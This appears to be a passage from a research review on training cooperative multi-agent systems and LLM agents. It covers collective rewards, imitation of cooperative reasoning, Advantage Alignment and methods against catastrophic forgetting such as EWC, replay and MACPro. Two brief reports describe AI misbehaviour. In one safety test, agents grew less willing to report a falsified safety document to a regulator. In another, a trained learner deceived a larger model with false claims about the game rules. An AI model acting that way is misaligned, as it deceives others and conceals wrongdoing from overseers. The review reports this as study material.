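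The agents started each game generously at every checkpoint, but at later checkpoints their contributions collapsed as the game went on. From step 150 onwards, no agent contributed in the final round in 71% of runs, compared with 23% at step 100. When agents could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training. Punishment gives a selfish agent a reason to contribute, so this result is equally consistent with the agents becoming more cautious and with them becoming more selfish.

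The remaining games don't settle the question:

- When two teams could spend tokens to harm each other, such spending fell from 56% of tokens at step 50 to about 2% between steps 150 and 165, then rose to 10–12%. The share that agents kept for themselves rose from 20% to between 47% and 58%. A pool that benefited all eight agents never received more than 1%.
- In a fishing game, agents asked for 1.00 to 1.06 times the sustainable quota at every checkpoint, and the stock never collapsed. The game states the quota, so agents could do well by reading it, and there was almost no room for improvement.
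- In another game, two of eight crew members had to leave and die so that the air would last for the rest. Unnecessary deaths fell from 0.73 per run at step 50 to 0.20 at step 200. At step 200, however, the crew ran out of air for the first time, in 2 of 30 runs, after most of those chosen by lot refused to leave.

The growing share of tokens that agents kept supports a simple rise in selfishness, but the declines in spite and unnecessary deaths are evidence against it. Agents that had only become better at calculating their own payoffs would behave similarly in most of these games, though that would not explain why public-goods contributions recovered after step 180.

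None of these changes can be credited to the collective reward, because there was no comparison run without it. Zarov and colleagues lacked the computing power for even a single-agent run on the same tasks. That run would also have removed the teammates, so it could not have separated the effects of teamwork and shared reward. A closer control would keep the organisation but reward each agent for its own contribution. The earliest game results come from step 50, so they also do not show what changed during the first 50 steps.

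The training method that Zarov and colleagues used in the long trading environments could also produce caution by itself, because it gives extra weight to avoiding ruin. It compares attempts by their final wealth raised to the power 0.26, which makes large gains count for much less. Suppose a model carried this risk aversion into a Stag Hunt where hunting stag pays 12 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the alternative is a guaranteed 4. A risk-neutral agent would hunt stag if the chance of success were above one-third, but the cautious agent would need a chance of about three-quarters. Nobody has tested whether the risk aversion did spread from trading to the Stag Hunt, but the agents' growing interest in guaranteed payoffs is what one would expect if it had.

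All the checkpoints also come from a single training run, so the significance tests cannot show that another run would change in the same way. In one safety test, the share of agents that reported a falsified safety document to a regulator fell from 68% at step 50 to a low of 36–38% around steps 165 to 170, and was back at 68% by step 190. Contributions to the public good were low over much of the same period. Both results may reflect a temporary shift in this particular model.

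### Imitating cooperative arguments

Hsing and colleagues trained a model on examples of cooperative reasoning rather than with rewards. Their training game, the Red-Black Game, is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams of five, with R = 3, S = −6, T = 6 and P = −3. In each of ten rounds, team members speak in turn and then decide by majority vote. Payoffs are multiplied by 3 in round 5, by 5 in round 8 and by 10 in round 10, so the last round accounts for 40% of the points available. A team that defects on a cooperator in that round earns 30 points more than it would by cooperating. As in Knez and Camerer's Prisoner's Dilemma, the game has a known end, so selfish teams would not cooperate in equilibrium.

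1. A larger model, Kimi-K2, played 10,000 games against nine opponent strategies. A prompt told it to argue for cooperation, respond to its teammates and stay principled after being exploited.
2. A filter kept examples in which the model chose to cooperate and justified this by the welfare of everyone involved, whatever the opponent had done. It removed reasoning based on retaliation or purely on outcomes.
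3. Qwen3-14B then learned to reproduce the remaining text. This is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples and receives no reward from the game.

In tests by Hsing and colleagues, cooperation on stories held out from training rose from 24.8% to 62.2% with one trained agent among four unmodified teammates. Much of the effect came from what the agent said, since the rate was 38% when it could only announce its vote. The trained agent also raised cooperation in teams of LLaMA and Mistral models. The stories and teammates changed in these tests, but the underlying game stayed the same.

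In the muted tests with three or four trained agents on a team of five, the opposing team may have exploited their cooperation. Trained agents that vote for cooperation form a majority on such a team, so it should cooperate every time. Yet the reported cooperation rate rose no higher than 50%, and the combined payoff was 0. Both figures would result if one team cooperated in every round and the other defected in every round. The cooperating team would then lose 150 points over the game, and its opponent would gain 150.

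The test outside the training game used *Sugarscape*, a simulation in which 100 agents on a grid need both sugar and spice to survive. Each agent uses up one faster than the other, so neighbours can benefit from trade. Neighbours talk, negotiate a trade and then either honour the agreement or break it, so the last step resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma. Hsing and colleagues compared a population of trained agents with a population of unmodified ones, and instructed both in the prompt to exploit others.

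| Result in *Sugarscape* | Trained population | Unmodified population |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions that ended in a completed trade | 91.5% | 21.6% |
| Survival rate | 85% | 13% |
| Average lifespan | 72.4 steps | 44.3 steps |
| Average wealth at death | 144.6 | 47.5 |

The unmodified population has the same original model and the same prompt, so it is the right baseline for prior knowledge. The large difference must therefore come from the fine-tuning. Among these studies, this is the strongest evidence that a change in behaviour carries over to a very different environment.

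What carried over is less clear. A completed trade requires a valid proposal, an agreement and two agents that keep their word, and fine-tuning on the output of a larger model could improve any of these. It could also make the model follow its prompt less closely, so that the trained agents played the exploiter less faithfully. The agents' scores for their own moral leaning, which run from −1 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism, barely changed. Both populations started at −0.8, and the trained agents moved by 0.046 on average. A third population, fine-tuned on the same amount of Kimi-K2's ordinary play, would show how much of the gain depends on cooperative reasoning.

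The test also never pairs trained agents with unmodified ones, which might exploit their cooperation. This omission matters because the filter removed the examples from which a model could learn to withdraw cooperation. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* cites earlier studies in which ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but could also make models easier for self-interested agents to exploit.

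### Learning to reciprocate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tried to train agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit. They started with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which copies of a model play each other and each maximises its own reward. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, every model they tried cooperated some of the time at first because of its prior knowledge, then moved towards defection as training continued. The game never changed, so the shift came from further training on rewards that favour defection.

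Their remedy is Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque and colleagues had developed for smaller networks. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average result in the same situation. Ordinary training strengthens actions with a positive advantage for the agent itself. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, so that the weight on an action is

own advantage + β × partner's advantage × sum of own past advantages.

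Ignoring the discounting of older rounds, suppose β = 1 and an action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for its partner. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the weight is −1 + 2 × 2 = 3, and training encourages the action. If they add up to −2, the weight is −5, and training discourages it. The agent learns to help its partner when its own earlier rounds have gone well and to stop when they have not. It needs its partner's advantages only during training, and afterwards plays from its own observations.

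The result is clearest in *Trust-and-Split*, one of the three games. Two players divide coins over several rounds. In each round, each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values the coins at 10 each, and the other values them at 1. The players exchange one message each and then say how many coins they want. Their combined reward is highest if they tell the truth and let the player with the winning hand take all the coins. The table gives the average reward per round for the agent in the first column.

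| Agent's training | With a copy of itself | With an agent trained on summed rewards | With an agent trained on its own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 27.5 | 50.6 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 44.9 | 26.2 |

Agents trained on summed rewards cooperate almost perfectly with each other, but their score falls to 17.5 with a selfish partner. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment score only 1.3 points less than a selfish agent in the same position. The selfish partner scores 30.0 with them, less than the 41.6 they score with each other, so a partner does better by cooperating with them than by defecting.

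These agents cooperate less fully than they protect themselves. Their normalised payoff with each other is 0.63, with the summed-reward agents' score as the benchmark for mutual cooperation. Piche and colleagues report that two of eight training runs ended in greedy play. The *Trust-and-Split* scores fit this report, with six runs near 46 and two near 27.5. The experimenters paired agents only within the same run, so these results do not include cross-play between separately trained copies.

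A reciprocal policy faces a harder test when its partner trains specifically to beat it. Piche and colleagues first trained a selfish learner against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, with its reasoning effort set to low. The learner found ways to exploit the larger model, such as claiming that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted such proposals. When a new learner trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent instead, it found no comparable advantage and learned to cooperate. Learners had also come to cooperate with amTFT agents in *Coins*, and this result extends that earlier finding to partners that negotiate in words.

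All of these tests vary the partner. Piche and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game, although a language model trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma could have read the rules of *Trust-and-Split* and played it without further training. Their only test of transfer applied the training method to another model, Olmo 3 7B, with the settings they had used for Qwen. In all three runs, the model's output became malformed after about 400 steps.

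## Forgetting when cooperative tasks are learned in sequence

The language models that Piche and colleagues trained lost their early cooperation because the game they were playing rewarded defection. Agents can also stop cooperating in one game because they are training on another task.

### How a second task overwrites the first

An agent's network uses the same weights for every task. When the agent moves from a Stag Hunt to a second task, training updates those weights using only the second task's rewards, even if the changes make the agent worse at the Stag Hunt. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that many settings of a large network's weights perform a task equally well. A setting that suits both tasks therefore probably exists close to the old one, but nothing in ordinary training keeps the weights there.

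When several agents learn together, one agent's forgetting can make its partner's policy useless. Suppose one cook leaves onions on a particular counter for another to collect. If the first cook starts using a different counter after training on another task, the second will wait in the wrong place even though its own policy hasn't changed. Hand-offs fail more often when both cooks forget. If each does its part correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, only 64% of hand-offs succeed.

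Agents that partly forget how to cooperate in a Stag Hunt may not recover when they return to the game, depending on its risk level. If forgetting has left each agent hunting stag only 80% of the time, further training restores cooperation at the lowest risk level in the gifting experiments but leads the agents to hunt hare at the two higher levels.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues propose elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the earlier task. When an agent that has learned task A trains on task B, it minimises

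L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)².

L_B is the loss on task B, θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_i is its value at the end of task A. The sum runs over all weights. Each weight behaves as if a spring of stiffness λF_i were pulling it back to its old value. The designer chooses λ to set how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

F_i comes from the Fisher information. For a policy, it is the average of

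(∂ log π(a|s) / ∂θ_i)²

over the situations s that the agent meets in task A and the actions a that it takes there. It is large if a small change in the weight would greatly change the probabilities of the agent's actions. EWC stores one such value per weight and so ignores how changes in different weights combine.

Suppose an agent playing a Stag Hunt has two weights, w₁ and w₂, both equal to 1 after training. It hunts stag with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = 3w₁ + 0.3w₂, so p is 96.4%. For this policy, a weight's Fisher value is the square of its coefficient in z times p(1 − p), which gives 0.309 for w₁ and 0.0031 for w₂. The second task has the loss ½(w₁ + w₂)², so any two weights that sum to 0 solve it. The table shows where training ends with λ = 10. The equal penalty uses the average of the two Fisher values for both weights.

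| | w₁ | w₂ | Loss on second task | Probability of hunting stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second task | 1 | 1 | 2 | 96.4% |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Equal penalty | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 80.9% |
| EWC | 0.98 | −0.92 | 0.002 | 93.5% |

With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the agent solves the second task almost perfectly by changing the weight that has little effect on hunting. Penalizing changes to every weight equally leaves the agent worse at both tasks.

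Whether 93.5% is high enough depends on the risk level. With R = 4, T = 3 and P = 1, the partner should keep hunting stag if S is −5 or −10, where the thresholds are 85.7% and 91.7%, but not if S is −20, where the threshold is 95.5%. The original 96.4% was enough in all three games. EWC's penalty limits how much the agent's behaviour changes, but it does not depend on how that change affects the partner's best response.

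Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) also preserves whatever the agent was doing when the first task ended. If a pair of agents had settled on hunting hare, EWC would help them keep doing so.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the same three kinds of training on images of handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels differently for each task. With no penalty, the network forgot the first task. With an equal penalty, it remembered more but could not learn the second task properly. With EWC, it did well on both.

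They then trained single networks on sets of ten Atari games, returning to the games several times. They capped each game's score at 1, which meant human-level play or better. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 out of 10. With EWC, the agents learned several games, though they scored less than ten separate networks would have. These agents also had a separate store of recent experience and a few separate parameters for each game, so the EWC penalty may not be enough by itself.

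A further test showed that the Fisher values underestimated the importance of some weights. Adding noise only to combinations of weights that should not have mattered, according to these values, lowered an agent's score about as much as noise that followed the values more loosely. In the two-weight example, w₂ causes about nine-tenths of the fall in z, although its Fisher value is a hundredth of that of w₁.

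### Measuring drift on the wrong task

Many training methods limit drift by penalising the KL divergence between the new policy and an older one, usually on data from the current task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this doesn't protect earlier tasks, because an agent can behave much as before on the current task while its behaviour on an earlier one changes. The experiments use vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and involve no cooperation between agents, but the argument applies to any policy.

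They prove that the average reward on an earlier task can fall by at most

B × √(H × D / 2).

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token. D has to be measured on the earlier task's questions, using the old model's answers. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 100 tokens, a D of 0.0002 limits the loss to 0.1. The same value measured on the new task gives no guarantee unless the two tasks are similar.

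For small changes in the weights, D is approximately half the sum, over all weights, of F_i times the squared change in weight i. Apart from the factor λ, this is the EWC penalty. EWC can therefore estimate drift on the earlier task without keeping any data from that task.

Luo and colleagues trained models on five tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Across three model sizes, they found that the current-task penalty did not consistently improve final accuracy and made the models worse at learning new tasks. It did help a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, a standard method, which ended with an average accuracy of 52.2% with the penalty and 48.5% without it.

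Their own method identifies the weights that changed most during each task and penalises later changes to them. With it, the 4-billion-parameter model reached a final accuracy of 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best existing reinforcement-learning method they tested. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 56.2%, so the benefit came from the choice of weights.

### A sequence of twenty kitchens

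Tomilin and colleagues tested EWC and seven other approaches in the *Overcooked* kitchens of their benchmark, MEAL. Because the agents share rewards, the results show whether they retain coordination skills, but not whether they would still risk being the only one to cooperate or resist a temptation to defect.

A program generates each kitchen by choosing its size, placing the pots, onions, plates and delivery points, and adding walls and agents. It discards any kitchen in which the agents could not make and deliver a soup. There are three levels of difficulty:

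- Level 1 kitchens are 6 or 7 tiles long and wide, and obstacles fill about 15% of the interior. One agent can often do the whole job.
- Level 2 kitchens are 8 or 9 tiles long and wide, with about 25% obstacles. Narrow passages often force agents to keep out of each other's way.
- Level 3 kitchens are 10 or 11 tiles long and wide, with about 35% obstacles. Walls often divide the kitchen, so that agents have to pass ingredients across counters.

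In the main experiment, two agents trained with independent PPO on 20 kitchens of the same level, spending 100 million steps in each and never returning to earlier ones. The agents always had access to the current kitchen's identity, and their network had a separate output layer for each kitchen.

The baseline, fine-tuning, has no protection against forgetting. EWC adds a new penalty after every kitchen and keeps all the old ones. Online EWC keeps a single penalty that pulls the weights towards their most recent values. After each kitchen, it multiplies the old Fisher values by 0.9 before adding the new ones. MAS works like EWC but rates a weight by how strongly it affects the network's output, and Online MAS gradually reduces the old ratings. PackNet reserves some of the network's weights for each kitchen and then freezes them. AGEM and ER-ACE reuse stored experience.

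The table gives averages over five runs. A score of 1 is the estimated output of one ideal cook. Forward transfer is positive if agents learned new kitchens faster than agents starting from scratch.

| Method | Level 1 score | Level 1 forgetting | Level 1 forward transfer | Level 3 score | Level 3 forgetting | Level 3 forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.70 | −0.32 | 0.01 | 0.59 | −0.59 |
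| EWC | 1.00 | 0.02 | −0.58 | 0.62 | 0.01 | −0.71 |
| MAS | 1.28 | 0.03 | −0.49 | 0.81 | 0.00 | −0.67 |
| Online EWC | 1.61 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 1.13 | 0.02 | −0.39 |
| Online MAS | 1.63 | 0.03 | −0.15 | 0.53 | 0.29 | −0.16 |
| AGEM | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.41 | −0.08 |
| ER-ACE | 1.10 | 0.19 | −0.24 | 0.65 | 0.37 | −0.43 |
| PackNet | 1.75 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 1.29 | 0.00 | −0.33 |

PackNet also had the best score at Level 2, with 1.38, just ahead of Online EWC with 1.34. MAS scored 1.07, AGEM 1.00, EWC 0.98, ER-ACE 0.88, Online MAS 0.76 and fine-tuning 0.05.

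### Keeping old skills and learning new ones

Protecting old skills tends to slow learning because weights that are held fixed cannot adapt to a new task. At Level 3, agents trained with EWC forgot almost nothing, but they learned new kitchens so slowly that they finished behind agents trained with AGEM, which forgot far more. Low forgetting can therefore mean that an agent learned little in the first place.

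Fine-tuning only partly fits this trade-off. It restricts nothing, yet at Level 1 its agents learned new kitchens more slowly than agents trained with five of the seven protective methods. One possible reason is that long training can make networks worse at learning. When Tomilin and colleagues put fine-tuned agents through the same ten kitchens ten times, their average reward while learning was about 20% lower on the later passes than on the first. The share of inactive neurons was 51%, compared with 41% after a single pass.

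The length of the sequence can reverse the ranking of methods. Over 10 Level 1 kitchens, EWC scored 1.60 and Online EWC 1.55, but over 100 kitchens, EWC scored 0.23 and Online EWC 1.45. If every kitchen gives a weight the same Fisher value, EWC penalizes changes to that weight 100 times as strongly after 100 kitchens as after the first. Online EWC gradually reduces the old values, so their total never exceeds ten times the first. The earliest kitchens therefore eventually have almost no influence on the penalty, although the agents' score over all 100 kitchens remained high.

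The learning algorithm affected the ranking less. HAPPO, which updates the agents one after another, raised the Level 1 score of EWC from 1.00 to 1.47 and that of Online EWC from 1.61 to 1.80. PackNet did best with independent PPO. Fine-tuning failed with every algorithm tested.

Starting with easier kitchens may help agents learn harder ones. Agents that trained on five Level 1 and five Level 2 kitchens before moving to Level 3 scored 0.65 at Level 3, compared with 0.33 for agents trained only at that level. The confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

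### Larger teams

Tomilin and colleagues also varied the number of agents, using Online EWC.

| Agents | Level 1 score | Level 1 forgetting | Level 2 score | Level 2 forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 0.03 | 1.34 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 0.21 | 1.43 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 1.03 | 0.69 |

The table doesn't fully support their conclusion that every added agent makes continual learning harder. A single agent forgot more than a pair at both levels, and at Level 2 a team of five forgot less than a team of four. But teams of four or five did forget far more than smaller ones at Level 2. This would be expected if each agent's drift also disrupts the others, though agents in larger teams also get in each other's way more often.

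The single agent scored 1.03, so a score slightly above 1 is not evidence of teamwork. One agent can exceed 1 because the estimate for one ideal cook adds cooking time to walking time, even though a cook can fetch a plate while the soup cooks.

In MEAL's other environments, the effect of team size on forgetting was mixed. In a navigation task, forgetting rose steadily from two agents to four. When agents had to spread out over landmarks, forgetting stayed near 0.05 as the team grew from three to eight, but the score fell from 0.52 to 0.18, so larger teams had less to forget. In a combat game, reported forgetting rose from 1.33 with five agents to 1.71 with eight. These figures are hard to interpret because the published formula cannot give a value above 1 unless some scores are negative.

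### What a steady score leaves out

Tomilin and colleagues generated kitchens in which no agent could make soup alone. With Online EWC, the score in these kitchens was barely lower at Level 1 (1.59, down from 1.61), but at Level 3 it fell from 1.13 to 0.82. They found more Level 3 kitchens in which the agents never established a working hand-off, so at least part of the drop came from failing to learn to cooperate rather than from forgetting.

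They also tried to measure whether agents keep a division of labour. Their index compares how often each agent takes each action, from 0 if the agents act identically to 1 if their actions never overlap. For EWC at Level 1, forgetting was 0.58 when calculated from this index but only 0.01 when calculated from the soup score. The agents kept delivering soup but behaved more alike than before.

It isn't clear that the agents had become worse at cooperating. The index stays the same when two agents swap jobs, and it may be lower for agents that can each do both jobs than for specialists. With fine-tuning, the same measure showed no loss at Level 1, although the agents had lost nearly all their ability to deliver soup. The index therefore measures differences in behaviour, which are not always useful for cooperation.

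Training an agent with a sequence of partners whose policies are frozen separates the agent's forgetting from changes in its partners' behavior. In one test, an agent trained with eight such partners in turn, including planners, agents that handled only onions or only plates, and one that never moved. With fine-tuning, the agent learned to work with each partner but lost most of that ability soon after the next one arrived. Online EWC and Online MAS preserved much more. In one standard kitchen, the agent's scores with its earliest partners stayed near or above 1 long after it stopped training with them.

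In a single comparison using EWC at Level 1, each agent was rewarded only for its own actions. The average score was 0.84, compared with 0.90 under shared rewards, and forgetting was 0.08, compared with 0.01. The confidence intervals overlapped for both measures. The agents competed for onions and pots, but each could often cook alone, so even this test gives little evidence about an agent that would lose by cooperating with a defector.

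### How different the tasks are

In a master's thesis, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) tested whether an agent forgets more when the second task is less like the first. A single agent had to find its way through a network of paths. It trained for 2,500 episodes on one network and 2,500 on an altered version, then returned to the first. Graham compared the number of steps the agent needed on the first network before and after it trained on the altered one.

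Over 100 trials at each of three network sizes, Graham found no statistically significant effect of task difference by itself. At the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was higher for very similar and very different networks than for those in between, but results varied widely and some degrees of difference were rare. The measure also counted change in either direction as forgetting, even when an agent had found a shorter route.

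The agent used a table with a separate value for each action at each point in the network, so learning one value could not directly overwrite another, as can happen when a neural network uses the same weights for both. Graham cites two earlier studies of neural networks that found the most forgetting when tasks were moderately similar. A plausible reason is that moderately similar tasks may use the same weights but need different values for them, while nearly identical tasks need nearly the same values and very different tasks can use different weights. In the digit experiments, Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that the sets of weights used in the network's early layers overlapped less when the tasks differed more.

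A Stag Hunt and a Prisoner's Dilemma could be a severe case of this conflict, because they can look identical to an agent and still require opposite choices. If the agent's input is the same in both games, no constraint on its weights can preserve a different policy for each. MEAL avoids this problem by giving agents the identity of their current kitchen and a separate output layer for each kitchen. Replacing those layers with a shared one cut the scores of EWC, MAS and ER-ACE to about a third. The Atari agents did almost as well without being told which game they were playing, but they could identify it from the screen.

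## Stored experience and separate components that preserve cooperation

Elastic weight consolidation protects an old policy by limiting how far training can move the network's weights. A designer can instead keep the data the agent learned from, or the part of the network that learned the old task. Researchers call both "memory", a term they also use for an agent's record of what its current partner has done.

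Replay stores some experience from earlier tasks and mixes it into later updates. It preserves whatever behaviour the stored rewards favour, even if those rewards are out of date. For example, in a Stag Hunt with R = 2, T = P = 1 and S = −2, if a partner's cooperation rate falls from 95% to 60%, the average payoff for hunting stag falls from 1.8 to 0.4, while hunting hare still earns 1. If half the training data comes from the old rounds and the agent's input doesn't distinguish them from new ones, its estimate for stag settles at 1.1. The agent therefore keeps hunting stag and earns 0.6 less per round than it would by hunting hare.

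A designer can preserve a policy exactly by giving a task its own component, such as an output layer, and freezing that component and everything it depends on. This requires no stored data, but the agent needs some way to select the right component when an old task returns.

A record of the current partner, such as amTFT's running debit or ARCTIC's risk capital, preserves information about the partner but not the agent's own skills. An agent can use the record to judge whether a partner is reliable enough to hunt with, but the record doesn't help if later training has overwritten the agent's ability to hunt.

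In *Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) have agents retrieve stored episodes that resemble the current one and use them as context for their next decision. The researchers report faster adaptation to unseen foraging and StarCraft tasks, all of which have shared goals.

### One partner after another

In *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning*, Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2021) compared replay with weight constraints in Hanabi, changing only the partner. Hanabi players see everyone's cards but their own, can give a limited number of hints, and share a single score of up to 25. Agents from different training runs often score badly together.

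1. The researchers trained more than 100 agents in self-play, using ten methods and a range of network designs.
2. They chose one agent as the learner and five others as its partners. In the hard version, the learner began with low scores with these partners.
3. The learner trained with each partner in turn, while the partners' policies stayed fixed.
4. After each partner, the researchers stored some of the learner's experience. With replay, each later update combined new data with an equal amount from every earlier partner.

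They also tested A-GEM, which uses stored data only as a check. If an update for the current partner would increase the average error on the stored data, A-GEM removes the part of the update that would cause the increase.

The table gives results for the hard version, averaged over five runs, with scores divided by 25. Adam and SGD are two standard procedures for updating a network's weights.

| Method | Score, Adam | Forgetting, Adam | Score, SGD | Forgetting, SGD |
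|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Replay | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| A-GEM | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| EWC | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Online EWC | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| All partners at once | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

With Adam, replay reduced forgetting about as much as online EWC did but produced a lower final score. Adding the amount forgotten back to the final score gives an average best score per partner of about 0.65 with replay, 0.77 with online EWC and 0.87 with no protection against forgetting. Replay therefore seems to have limited learning more than online EWC did.

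Switching from Adam to SGD reduced forgetting more than any of the protective methods did with Adam. But with SGD, none of those methods scored higher than unprotected training, and even training with all the partners at once reached only 0.50. Forgetting under SGD was probably low partly because the learner had learned so little.

Training with successive partners also helped learners cooperate with unfamiliar agents. One learner's average score with 20 such agents rose from 8.2 to 16.3 out of 25 after sequential training with replay, while its self-play score fell from 23.9 to 20.9. The best learner reached 19.2 with unfamiliar agents, but it had already scored 17.8 before this training because it had also trained to predict its own hidden cards.

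These partners never learned and could not gain by exploiting the learner. Nekoei and colleagues say the design could extend to games with conflicting interests, but in their preliminary experiments, current methods found it extremely difficult to handle partners that keep learning.

### Choosing among stored policies

MACPro, the method in *Multi-agent Continual Coordination via Progressive Task Contextualization* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2023), gives a team several output layers, or heads, on top of a shared network. It adds a head only when a new task differs enough from the old ones.

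1. An encoder condenses each episode into a short numerical summary. Training pulls summaries from the same task together, pushes those from different tasks apart, and makes them useful for predicting what happens next, including the reward.
2. When a new task arrives, the team tries each existing head on it and compares the new summaries with the stored ones.
3. If the closest match is near enough, the tasks share a head. Otherwise the team adds one. A penalty limits changes to the shared network.
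4. At test time, each agent sees only its own observations. It tries randomly chosen heads for 20 episodes, then picks the head whose stored summaries best match what it observed.

The researchers combined the method with QMIX, a standard algorithm for shared-reward tasks. Average performance rose from 0.20 to 0.90 across five foraging tasks and from 0.27 to 0.80 in a predator–prey game. The team needed only four heads for a sequence of ten predator–prey tasks.

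Agents had to choose the right head as well as keep the old ones. Performance dropped sharply when they chose a head at random, but MACPro did about as well as a version that was given the correct head. In foraging, removing the training that teaches agents to recognise tasks from their own observations cut average performance from 0.90 to 0.27.

This procedure would have trouble distinguishing two Stag Hunts that differ only in S. MACPro computes its summaries from states and observations, so the games look the same unless the states or observations include the payoffs. Even if they do, an agent sees S only when it hunts stag alone. If its partner cooperates 98% of the time, an agent that always hunts stag has only a one-in-three chance of seeing S in 20 rounds.

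*Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) argues that MACPro is impractical where tasks are unpredictable because it depends on hand-built test environments. *Offline Multi-agent Continual Cooperation via Skill Partition and Reuse* also stores reusable parts, but learns them from recorded data. It proposes to keep discovering coordination skills as tasks arrive, since a skill library of fixed size suffers from interference and forgetting.

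### General relations and task-specific decisions

In *From General Relation Patterns to Task-Specific Decision-Making in Continual Multi-Agent Coordination* (Yao, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a shared module learns which teammates and opponents matter to an agent, and a second module turns that information into actions for the current task.

1. The shared module splits an agent's observation into features of the agent itself, each teammate and everything else, such as enemies.
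2. An attention mechanism gives each teammate and each other entity a weight, then adds up their features in proportion to those weights. The result has the same size however many entities are present. A penalty encourages the agent to concentrate on a few of them.
3. A recurrent network combines this result with the agent's own features and its history in the episode.
4. A hypernetwork, meaning a network whose output is the weights of another network, receives a learned vector that identifies the task. It produces the layer that estimates the value of each action. For actions aimed at a particular entity, such as attacking an enemy, this layer evaluates each target separately, so the number of targets can change.

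Each module has its own protection. For the shared module, the method rates a weight's importance by multiplying the weight by the gradient of the loss and squaring the result, which approximates the effect of removing the weight. It then penalises changes to important weights, much as EWC does. For the hypernetwork, it penalises changes in the output for earlier task vectors:

(λ / (c − 1)) × sum over earlier tasks k of ‖f(e_k) − f_old(e_k)‖².

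Here c is the number of the current task, e_k is the vector for task k, f is the current hypernetwork, and f_old is a copy from before the current task. The hypernetwork can therefore keep reproducing the old decision layers without storing a separate head for each task.

The penalty on the shared module is weaker when the team earns little in its first episodes on a new task, which gives agents more freedom to learn something unfamiliar. In a Stag Hunt, though, a run of defections by a new partner would also lower early rewards, and so weaken the module's protection when cooperation was already at risk.

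The main experiment used four StarCraft battles in sequence: five marines against six, twelve against twelve, five against five, and eight against nine. Agents reached win rates of 87.5%, 100%, 100% and 91% on these battles as they learned each one. With an ordinary decision layer instead of the hypernetwork, they won only 59% in the last battle. Over three runs, the full method retained performance on earlier battles better than EWC and replay. When the researchers removed the shared module's penalty, performance on the first battle fell soon after training on the second began.

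They then tested the agents on five battles that had not appeared in training. The table shows average win rates.

| Battle | Relation-pattern method | EWC | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | 86.5% | 47.7% | 91.6% |
| 8 against 8 | 100% | 95.3% | 99.6% |
| 10 against 10 | 100% | 87.3% | 99.6% |
| 10 against 11 | 90.3% | 89.8% | 63.1% |
| 15 against 15 | 96.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |

The clearest advantage is in the largest battle. Elsewhere at least one of the older methods came close or did better.

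In Level-Based Foraging, agents can collect a piece of food only if their combined levels are high enough. Yao and colleagues report that their method also prevents forgetting in this environment. In separate tests on four individual foraging tasks, it did better than several policy-based methods, especially on larger maps with more agents and food. Those tests show that attending to relations helps agents coordinate, but they don't measure retention.

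All of these tasks reward the team as a whole. Task-specific decision layers could in principle also handle a Stag Hunt and a Prisoner's Dilemma if the agent had the right task vector. *One by One, Continual Coordinating with Humans via Hyper-Teammate Identification* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) deals with successive partners rather than tasks, using hypernetworks to generate an agent's parameters to suit different teammates' strategies.

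### Freezing the graph encoder

Marzi, Hendawy and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks in which a graph describes how agents depend on each other, with agents as nodes and their connections as edges. Their policy combines a graph encoder, which builds a representation of each agent from its own features and its neighbours', with an action module, which uses that representation to choose what the agent does.

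1. Both parts train on the first task.
2. The encoder's weights then stay frozen for all later tasks. It can still produce different representations, because each task supplies a different graph.
3. Only the action module keeps learning, with EWC or another method to protect it. In the experiments it has a separate head for each task, and the agents receive the task's identity.

The researchers justify freezing the encoder with a bound on how much performance on an old task can change. Up to a constant, the change is no larger than the combined effects of changes in the encoder and in the action module. Freezing the encoder makes its contribution zero, but changes in the action module can still cause forgetting.

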